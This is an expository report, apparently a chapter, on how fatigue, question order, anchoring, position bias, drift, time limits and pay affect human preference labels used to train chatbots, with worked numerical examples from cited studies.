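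The most direct approach is to have other people rate quality according to the guidelines and include their ratings in the model, so that the length effect is what the ratings don't explain. This works only if length doesn't also sway the raters. In the worked example, the longer answer was 0.4 points worse but won 55% of the time, which corresponds to a total advantage of 0.2 points. If its length leads the raters to score it 0.1 points better than the shorter answer, the regression will find a length effect of only 0.1 instead of 0.6. Wu and Aji's participants gave longer answers higher marks for accuracy when neither answer contained factual errors, which suggests that this is a real danger. Careless ratings can cause the opposite mistake. If longer answers usually are better and the ratings miss some of the improvement, the regression will attribute it to length.

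Community Alignment records who gave each label, which makes it possible to compare annotators. They strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided the annotators nearly as much. If the preference came from a shared instruction, most people would likely lean the same way, so personal taste probably plays a large part. But taste is hard to separate from usefulness. One annotator said a list made a planned bike route easier to read and understand, which is a good reason to prefer it.

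## Fatigue, ordering and anchoring within a labeling session

An annotator with stable tastes can still judge the same two answers differently depending on how long they have been working, which answer is on the left, and how good the previous pair was. Guidelines don't normally tell annotators to consider these factors, so a label that changes because of them no longer follows the guidelines.

Fatigue is a loss of care as the session goes on. An ordering effect is a change in a label caused by the order of the items, questions or answers. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier item, score or suggested label on the next judgment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists all three among the problems of collecting preferences. Most measurements of these effects come from other tasks, such as labeling tweets as hateful, so the effects may be larger or smaller when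 people compare chatbot answers.

### Fatigue

Checking an answer takes effort, so a tired annotator will probably check less and rely more on surface cues. By the earlier estimate, major errors decided about 56% of the labels from Wu and Aji's experts. If tiredness lowered this to 40%, their accuracy would fall from 87% to 83% when the longer answer was correct, but from 69% to 57% when the shorter one was. A test made up mostly of pairs in which the longer answer is correct would miss much of this decline.

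Researchers can isolate fatigue only if they randomize the order of items, so that late items are no harder than early ones, and know the correct labels. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) randomized the order but did not have the correct labels. Each of their 908 crowdworkers received a batch of 50 tweets to label as hate speech or offensive language, which is a different task from preference labeling. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive.

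Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may cause the decline. A tweet may also seem milder after dozens of nasty ones, or people may have been too harsh at the start and the later labels were better. These explanations are hard to separate because everyone who labeled a given batch saw it in the same order. The decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and screen layout, and people who clicked through 100 screens didn't show a clearly larger decline than those who saw 50.

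Tired people might also speed up or repeat the same label without thinking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured both in three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed had no relation to how well the students agreed, so practice may explain much of the speedup. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign that two of the students were labeling without thinking.

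The longer runs are weak evidence of this. About 42% of the tweets in the final dataset are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. If tweets with this mix come in random order, a perfectly careful annotator will produce runs with an average length of:

1 / (1 − (0.42² + 0.43² + 0.15²)) ≈ 1.6

The late runs were only a little longer than that, and a batch with more tweets of one kind could explain the difference. These changes also happened over several weeks, so they may have little to do with fatigue within a session.

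Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, measured fatigue in preference labeling with three ways of recording a preference between two answers: choosing one answer, using a 5-point scale, and using sliders to enter support for and opposition to each answer. Five professional annotators used each method. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour with the choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders, the method Du proposed.

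The results don't explain how Du measured quality over a session, so it isn't clear what these numbers mean. A formula for a quality score appears later, but it uses a measure of hesitation that Du recorded only for the slider group. If quality meant accuracy and started at 0.90, a loss of 0.08 an hour would mean that annotators given the simple choice did no better than chance after five hours. That decline seems too steep for professionals, unless the sessions were short.

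The comparison between methods is also uncertain because each group had only five annotators. Du gives no error margins for the hourly rates. If we assume, for illustration, that individual annotators' rates of decline had a standard deviation of 0.05 an hour, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. The observed gap of 0.05 between the simple choice and the sliders would then be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Labeling thousands of examples wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from which five people happened to be in each group.

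The decline in all three groups is somewhat more convincing because it involves 15 people. But a group average could fall because everyone got slightly worse or because one person stopped trying. The study makes it plausible that preference annotators tire, as most people would expect, but developers can't use it to decide how long a session should be.

### Question order and screen layout

Annotators often answer several questions about one item, and the order of the questions can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of five layouts and collected the labels that Beck and colleagues analyzed for fatigue. All five layouts used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, so differences in the labels should come from the layout or from chance.

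| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

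Asking about hate speech and offensive language on the same screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets for one question and then again for the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. Fatigue could explain this, and the researchers suggest it as a reason their models had more trouble predicting offensive-language labels collected in the second pass. The models showed no similar pattern for hate speech.

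Question order had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe. People labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question on offensive language. The comparable figures in the table are 29.6% and 28.2%. Order effects can evidently differ a lot between two versions of nearly the same task, so neither result is a reliable guide to preference labeling.

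The researchers then trained separate versions of BERT, an older language model useful for classifying text, on the labels from each layout. On a shared test set, balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on positive and negative cases, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. The models' predictions differed more than these scores suggest. For offensive language, chance-corrected agreement between two models was as low as 0.68 when one was trained on labels from the single-screen layout, and as high as 0.90 between two of the others.

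The layout therefore seems to affect what a model learns, even though everyone labels the same tweets using the same definitions. But the experiment tested each layout with only one group of people. Two groups using the same layout would also have produced somewhat different labels and models, so the layout can't account for all of the disagreement.

None of this evidence comes from preference labeling. In the closest study, by Hosking and colleagues, completing a checklist first led people to give errors more weight when they scored chatbot answers overall. Putting a checklist before the overall score can therefore help annotators follow guidelines that emphasize errors. A developer could choose the order deliberately and record it with the guidelines.

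### Carry-over from the previous item

Items can influence each other even when they have nothing in common. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing data from several tasks, none of which involved preferences between chatbot answers. They used a regression of the form:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct label + noise

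If people judge each item on its merits, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means people tend to switch labels from one item to the next, perhaps because they expect a mix of labels and feel that a "no" is due after a "yes," or because the previous item makes the current one look different by contrast. A positive β₁ means each judgment tends to stay close to the previous one.

In one task, crowdworkers decided which of two events in a text happened first. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, β₁ was −0.57 in the logistic version of the regression. This implies that if an item would get a particular label 50% of the time when the previous item got the opposite label, it would get that label only about 36% of the time when the previous item got the same one. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, β₁ was −0.17, which implies a drop from 50% to 46%.

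In machine translation ratings, by contrast, scores moved toward the previous score. Workers scored translations from 0 to 100, and a translation that followed a low-scoring one got a score 0.18 standard deviations lower than one that followed a high-scoring one. β₁ was 0.03 among reliable workers and 0.19 among those whose work had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, whereas fatigue would be expected to increase it. These workers were probably still learning to use the scale at the start.

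The influence may be weaker when other work comes in between. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect among reliable workers who rated the emotions in news headlines, perhaps because they made six other ratings before returning to the same emotion. Comparing two long chatbot answers also involves a lot of reading between verdicts. However, an annotator interviewed for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) did describe the effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is one person's impression, and the task was to rate single texts rather than compare pairs.

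### Left and right in pairwise choices

Evidence from preference labeling itself suggests that response order has a small effect. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) dataset, annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points, which is a split of roughly 52.5% to 47.5% with ties excluded, or a lead of 0.10 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. Annotators may have remembered the second response better because they had just read it. But stronger models may also have written more of the second responses, in which case annotators could have been right to prefer them.

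Randomizing positions rules out that second explanation. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that with randomized positions, people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. An even split could still hide opposite habits, since annotators who favor the first response could cancel out those who favor the second.

Showing annotators the same pair again with the sides swapped can reveal whether they choose by position. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, did this with 10% of its comparisons, and the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them on average. An annotator who chooses purely by position should pick a different winner after the swap, so on average annotators decided fewer than 10% of these comparisons by position alone.

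Showing annotators the same pair again in reverse order can understate the effect of position, because they may remember their earlier judgment. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation ranking, didn't run this test on people for that reason. Showing each order to different annotators avoids the problem but mixes personal disagreements with the effect of position.

Position bias affects training mainly when position is related to something else, such as which model wrote the answer. Suppose answer A would lead by 1 point without position bias, and being second adds 0.10 points. A will win 75.0% of the time when it is second and 71.1% when it is first. If positions are random, the average is 73.1%, almost exactly the rate without the bias, so the effect is nearly harmless. If the model that wrote A always supplies the second answer, the reward model will learn a lead of 1.1 points.

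### Scores that depend on earlier scores

Anyone who scores answers one at a time has to decide what a middling score means before seeing the rest. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this by showing crowdworkers circles one by one and asking them to score each circle's size relative to the whole set. The workers couldn't change earlier scores. Because circles have a definite size, uncertainty about quality didn't affect the scores.

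In one experiment, two groups of 25 workers saw ten circles each. The last five were large for both groups, but the first five were small for one group and large for the other. Workers gave the last five an average score of 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones.

This gap doesn't measure error, because the instructions asked for relative scores and the two groups saw different sets. If raters had known their whole set perfectly, the correct averages would be 8 and 5.5, which are even further apart. Better evidence of bias comes from the second group, which saw the same five large circles twice and gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second. Under preference guidelines that define each point on a scale in absolute terms, as Project Lily's seem to, the score for the same item shouldn't change in this way.

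Wang and Pananjady describe the process with a simple model:

score = r / (t + 1)

Here t is the item's place in the sequence and r is its rank among the items so far, with 1 for the worst. The first item gets 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 2/3 if it is better than the first and 1/3 if it is worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, these scores become 5 and 3, so an ordinary second answer is rated two points higher after a very poor answer than after a very good one.

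The sequence below applies the model to four invented answers, starting with a very poor one.

| Answer | True rank (1 = worst) | Rank so far | Model score | On a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 | 5.5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2/5 | 3.4 |

The second answer looks good because the first was poor. Before reaching the fourth, the annotator has seen two better answers, so they score it below the first even though it is better than the first. A developer who turns these scores into pairwise comparisons will get one of the six wrong.

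Workers made the same mistake with circles. When 50 people saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and then the second smallest, only 10 scored the last circle above the first. Of the 25 who remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger, 16 had scored the two wrongly. When another 50 people saw the two small circles in swapped positions, 49 scored them in the right order.

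The correction method reverses the model. It multiplies each score by t + 1 to estimate the item's rank at that point, then inserts the item into the list at that rank. For the fourth answer, 2/5 × 5 = 2, so the method correctly places it second from the bottom, above the first answer. Because real scores are noisy, the method looks for the ranking whose predicted scores are closest to the ones people gave. In simulations and on the circle data, it often ranked items more accurately than the raw scores did.

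Preference annotators usually see all the answers to a prompt before they finish, and experienced ones already know what typical answers look like. Both should reduce the problem. The correction could also do harm where the model is wrong. The model assumes that a poor item raises the next score, but in the translation ratings a poor item slightly lowered it.

### Suggested labels as anchors

A suggestion on the screen is a stronger anchor than an earlier item because it is about the item the annotator is judging. Researchers can isolate its effect by having similar people label the same items with and without it. People in the studies below did tasks other than comparing chatbot answers.

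Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted in the interface. These workers adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each label appeared. They generally felt more confident but weren't faster, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Grading the same model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance.

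Anchoring affects trained annotators too. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied five students with months of experience labeling sentence grammar. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected labels made by a person, and two others each corrected the output of a different program. The programs were about equally accurate when judged against the corrected human labels, but each scored higher than the other when judged against the corrected version of its own output. Another student, who didn't know where the labels came from, preferred the corrected human labels in 57–64% of disagreements.

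Good suggestions can also help. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), students judged what tweets said about pandemic measures. Seven students without suggestions were right on 71% of the test tweets, and seven who saw suggestions from a fixed model were right on 91%. But the suggestions on these tweets were right 97% of the time, so a student who accepted every one would have done better. The model had trained on tweets from the same set, and its accuracy on tweets it hadn't seen was only about 68%. The 20-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary suggestions affect accuracy.

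Annotators may trust a model's suggestions more as they go along. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators labeling topics questioned the model's labels at first and then grew more comfortable with them. The German students, however, accepted about as many suggestions in their second round as in their first (72% and 73% with the fixed model). In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who were skeptical of AI caught more of the errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports.

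In preference labeling, the anchor could be the response a reward model scored highest, a preset score or another annotator's label. It will usually raise agreement, because it shifts everyone's labels in the same direction. Among the German students, chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with them. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels follow the guidelines when it comes from a shared influence, such as an anchor or a chatbot that the annotators all secretly consult.

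### What averaging and other remedies can fix

Averaging several people's labels removes an effect only if the effect pushes their labels in different directions. In the translation data, scores given after a good translation differed from those given after a bad one by 0.18 standard deviations for single workers. Averaging 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns a shared bias into noise that averaging can reduce. Their argument is sound, but they didn't run the experiment with separate orders.

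| Effect | Does averaging over annotators remove it? |
|---|---|
| Careless mistakes late in a session | Partly, if annotators reach the item at different times |
| Question order and screen layout | No, if everyone uses the same screens |
| Carry-over from the previous item | Mostly, if each annotator has a separate random order |
| Preference for one side of the screen | Mostly, if each annotator sees the answers in random positions |
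| Suggested label | No, if everyone sees the same suggestion |

The remedy for anchoring on a suggested label is to collect the annotator's own label first and show the suggestion afterwards, if at all. For scores that drift with recent items, Wang and Pananjady point to essay grading for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Full-time graders learn the usual range of quality, and occasional essays with known scores can show when a grader's scoring has drifted. Gold items, which have known labels, could reveal drift among preference annotators too.

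None of these studies tested breaks or shorter sessions. Both would probably reduce fatigue, but shorter sessions could make anchoring worse. If annotators have to get used to the scale each time they start, as the translation workers seem to have done, they will give more of their labels while the previous item influences them most.

A developer could test whether accuracy falls during a session by randomly assigning session lengths and placing gold items at random points, including pairs in which the shorter answer is correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, the developer would need about 1,100 gold labels from early in the sessions and another 1,100 from late in them, and more if some annotators tire much faster than others.

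## Self-consistency and drift over long projects

Preference projects can last for months, and an annotator who is careful in every session may still apply the same guidelines differently in June than in January. When this change is gradual, it is called drift. A developer can check for changes by showing annotators some of the same items again. The share of these items that an annotator labels the same way both times is the annotator's self-consistency.

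An annotator who chooses A and later chooses B in the same comparison has departed from the guidelines at least once, provided the guidelines settle that comparison and haven't changed in between. If the guidelines leave the comparison open, both labels are acceptable.

### What repeated labels can show

Every reversal on a settled comparison between two answers contains one right label and one wrong one. An annotator with a self-consistency of s must therefore have an accuracy within these limits:

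(1 − s)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + s)/2

High self-consistency doesn't prove that an annotator follows the guidelines, because two matching labels can both be wrong. An annotator with 80% self-consistency could have an accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, and so is someone who misread a rule on the first day and has applied the wrong version ever since. Low self-consistency on settled comparisons does prove that an annotator departs from the guidelines.

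Comparing self-consistency with agreement between annotators can help explain why they disagree. If annotators shared one standard and differed only through random mistakes, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. If they agree with themselves more often, they probably have different but stable readings of the task, or they remember their earlier labels. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators and not only from ambiguous items. A developer who finds this pattern needs clearer guidelines or better annotator training. If self-consistency is as low as agreement between annotators, the disagreement is more likely to come from carelessness or very close comparisons.

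Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. In each of two batches, both saw 40 earlier items again under new identifiers. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, while they agreed with each other on 74% of items. The gap between self-agreement and mutual agreement was small overall but much larger for the label "annoying", so the two seem to have had different and fairly stable tastes. They were free to decide what annoyed them, so no label broke a rule.

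### Repeating chatbot comparisons after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries. Only one answer drew on personal memories they had supplied. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

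| First preference | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Overall | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate has a standard error of more than 5 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the stability of strong and slight preferences about one time in six, although strong preferences probably are more stable. Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on strong ones.

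Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals, since a move to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. The participants had no guidelines that settled the comparisons. They chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and people can reasonably want something different three days later. If guidelines had settled these comparisons and all 24 mismatches were reversals, the participants' accuracy could have been no higher than 84%.

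The 68% therefore roughly indicates how stable labels are when annotators rely on their own taste, as they tend to do when instructions lack detail. The researchers chose pairs with substantial differences, so labels on closer pairs might be even less stable.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't reflect genuine preferences, because people often answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use 100-point scales.

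The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. The gap averaged 35 points. They read each case and decided what had probably caused the gap.

| Their interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
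| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

No sensible guidelines would justify scoring the greeting both 10 and 100. But the neutral reply about Kanye West would score well for balance under some guidelines and poorly for evasiveness under others, so without a rule either score is defensible. In a project with guidelines, a gap in those guidelines could explain what Ghafouri and colleagues call an opinion formed on the spot.

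Some of the cases may not be inconsistencies. The researchers matched the prompt, the response and the model, but not the earlier conversation. In one case, a user thanked the chatbot for its "very helpful advice" and the chatbot said they were welcome. The annotator scored this reply 100 once and 50 another time, perhaps because the advice itself had been better in the first conversation.

The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts (20%) had score gaps of at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same response. In the other 71, annotators were scoring different responses, so different scores could well be right. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure is hard to reconcile with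 the 20% and probably comes from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs described in an appendix.

PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar ones. They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
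|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Annotators as a group evidently found the second reactor prompt milder, so they may have noticed a difference that the researchers considered unimportant. The app prompts are better evidence of inconsistency because their average scores were almost the same, even though more than a fifth of annotators gave the two prompts very different scores. Some annotators must have scored the second prompt higher than the first, and others lower.

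In each of the other four pairs, a single researcher had judged one prompt to be more harmful. In 7.9% of these cases, annotators scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher, though some may have had reasons to disagree with the researcher.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the labels a developer would end up with. They did not use repeated items to identify these annotators. Instead, they had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme in which an annotator had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

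inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the annotator's scores

A ratio near 0 means the annotator gave everything in the theme similar scores, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores. The researchers called annotators inconsistent if their ratio was above the median.

This measure is questionable because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two themes each contain five mild prompts and five severe ones. An annotator who gives 80 to everything in the first theme and 20 to everything in the second has a ratio of 0. An annotator who gives 20 to every mild prompt and 80 to every severe one has a ratio of about 1, and would probably count as inconsistent despite applying a sensible standard perfectly. The ratio may therefore partly measure whether people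 judge by topic or by severity.

The annotators with low ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, filtering out those with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from annotators with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from those with high ratios changed it on 11. They don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

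Using any smaller pool can also change close verdicts, and the simulation did not test removing a random half of the pool. The results make it plausible that the choice of annotators affects harm labels, but they don't show that the remaining labels were more faithful to any guidelines. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Falling agreement across seven batches

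In the Setswana sentiment study, Abdulmumin and colleagues also tracked agreement among the three students over seven batches of 500 tweets, which took about ten weeks. The written guidelines included worked examples and, for the hardest distinction, a rule that a factual statement about a bad event was neutral while explicit criticism was negative.

Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Long runs of identical labels also became more common, mainly from the fifth batch on. Agreement was only slightly lower on longer tweets than on short ones, so there is little sign that the tweets had become harder.

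This looks like drift, but agreement also depended heavily on when the students worked.

| Time between the first and last label on a tweet | Tweets | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret unclear cases alike. Those similarities seem too weak to explain almost perfect agreement. Students who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and discussing it, even if the software hides their labels from one another, though the paper has no direct evidence that they did so.

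In the first two batches, less than a day passed on average between the first and last label, compared with more than 20 days in the last batch. If the students did confer early on, their early agreement was artificially high, and the later figures better reflect how they applied the guidelines on their own. Having students label some tweets twice would have shown whether any student's standard had changed. Comparing both sets of labels with correct ones would have shown whether that standard had moved towards the guidelines or away from them.

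### Four causes that look alike

Public preference datasets seldom allow even this kind of analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used ones lack the repeated items or time information needed to check whether people's labels are stable, so outsiders can't use them to measure drift properly. A developer has more data, but a trend in the labels can have at least four causes:

- The annotators change. They may forget a rule or come to rely on a shortcut.
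- The developer revises the guidelines, as one worker said happens often on Project Lily.
- The staff turns over. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, for example, dismissed its lowest performers.
- The model's answers change because the developer has trained it further.

Only the first of these is drift. The others can produce the same trend even if every annotator keeps applying a given text the same way.

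A fixed set of comparisons that annotators relabel every month can tell the four causes apart. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time in January and 70% of the time in June, and half of the June annotators joined after January. In January, they also chose the longer answer 60% of the time on the fixed set. The table shows what the developer would find in June under each cause. (The numbers are invented.)

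| Cause of the change | New work, all annotators | Fixed set, long-serving annotators | Fixed set, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving annotators changed | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Guidelines changed | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Staff turned over | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Model's answers changed | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Labels on new work look the same whether the cause is annotator drift, a guideline revision, turnover, or a change in the answers being labeled. If long-serving annotators have drifted, newcomers who have just learned the guidelines still label the fixed set as people did in January. A revision changes both groups' labels on that set, while turnover changes only the newcomers'. If neither group's labels have changed, the new answers must be different.

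The rate can change for several reasons at once. If it rises from 60% to 72% on new work but only to 67% on the fixed set, about 7 points of the rise probably come from changes in the annotators, staff or guidelines, and about 5 from changes in the answers.

In practice, newcomers may pick up habits from long-serving colleagues, in which case drift will affect both groups and look like a revision. The dates can help tell them apart, since a revision should cause a sudden change and drift a gradual one. Changes in the answers can also cause drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that the share of items in a category can affect how readily annotators apply it. If serious errors become rare, annotators may start to treat minor ones as serious, even in the fixed set.

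### How many repeats a developer needs

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15–20 repeats per person. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Having an annotator relabel 20 items is enough to catch most people who label at random, although someone tossing a coin would match 14 or more of their earlier labels about 6% of the time. Twenty items are too few to track one person's drift, because if an annotator's true self-consistency is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

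Tracking groups is more practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, a developer would need roughly 350 labels from a group at each of the two dates, assuming the labels are independent. Annotators will start to remember the comparisons if they see all of them every month, so each person should get a different part of the set each time.

The developer also needs to know which labels the guidelines call for. A rise from 60% to 70% in how often annotators choose the longer answer shows that their labels have changed, but not whether they have improved. The guideline writers should therefore label the fixed set at the start and again whenever they revise the text. If the new guidelines favor more detail, 70% may be the correct rate, and an annotator who still chooses the longer answer 60% of the time may be following the old version.

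## Time limits and pay: worker accounts, surveys and experiments

Annotators who know the guidelines well still need time to apply them. The vendor usually sets the time limit and pay for each task, and either can leave annotators worse off for working carefully. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from journalists' interviews and a union survey. Evidence on how pay affects accuracy comes from experiments with crowdworkers, mostly on simpler tasks than comparing chatbot answers.

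### What each pay scheme rewards

If a vendor pays $5 a task, an annotator who works carefully and spends 20 minutes on each task earns $15 an hour, while one who rushes and spends 10 minutes earns $30.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) offers a simple model of how time pressure affects labels. An annotator either judges a comparison carefully or labels it at random. The share judged carefully is the annotator's commitment, which annotators may adjust in response to how the company checks and pays them. If careful labels are right 90% of the time, random labels are right 50% of the time, and ten minutes is enough to judge only half of the comparisons carefully, the annotator is right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time.

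The table shows what the two annotators would earn per hour under different schemes. (The amounts are invented.)

| Pay scheme | Careful: 20 minutes, 90% right | Hurried: 10 minutes, 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| $5 a task | $15.00 | $30.00 |
| $15 an hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $15 an hour, but at most 10 paid minutes a task | $7.50 | $15.00 |
| $5 a task, plus $5 for each correct label | $28.50 | $51.00 |
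| $5 for each correct label, minus $5 for each wrong one | $12.00 | $12.00 |

A cap on paid time per task makes hourly pay much like a piece rate, because a careful annotator who spends twenty minutes on a task capped at ten works the second ten minutes unpaid. Without a cap, annotators gain nothing by hurrying, but the vendor pays twice as much for that label and can't easily tell whether the annotator spent the extra ten minutes checking facts or taking a break.

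The bonus for correct labels makes the problem worse. The hurried annotator makes more mistakes but finishes twice as many tasks, and so earns 4.2 bonuses an hour against 2.7. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because even random guessing gets half of two-way comparisons right, which at twice the speed yields as many correct labels as a perfect score at the slower speed. In this example, deductions for wrong labels work only if they exceed $5. A vendor could also pay a bonus for average accuracy over many tasks. Even a small one would favor care if added to uncapped hourly pay, but under the piece rate it would have to make up for the $15 an hour lost by working slowly.

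Vendors can also remove annotators who score badly. Hurrying earns an annotator an extra $1,500 over 100 hours of piece-rate work. If losing the job would cost the annotator $3,000, hurrying still pays unless it raises the risk of removal during those hours by more than 50 percentage points. A vendor that removes people for being slow gives them another reason to hurry.

The calculation leaves out the pride many annotators take in their work. It also treats hurried labels as random, though hurried annotators are more likely to rely on surface cues.

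### Google's annotators at Appen and GlobalLogic

Some of the best-documented time limits come from companies that rate answers for Google. The Bloomberg report *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on interviews with six contract workers and on internal documents. The documents showed complicated instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer from Bard, which Google later replaced with Gemini. Workers could earn as little as $14 an hour.

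Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He later claimed that annotators could get two minutes for work that needed 15, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). The three-minute deadlines are better evidence than this one former employee's estimate because they appear in documents. Stackhouse also told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions.

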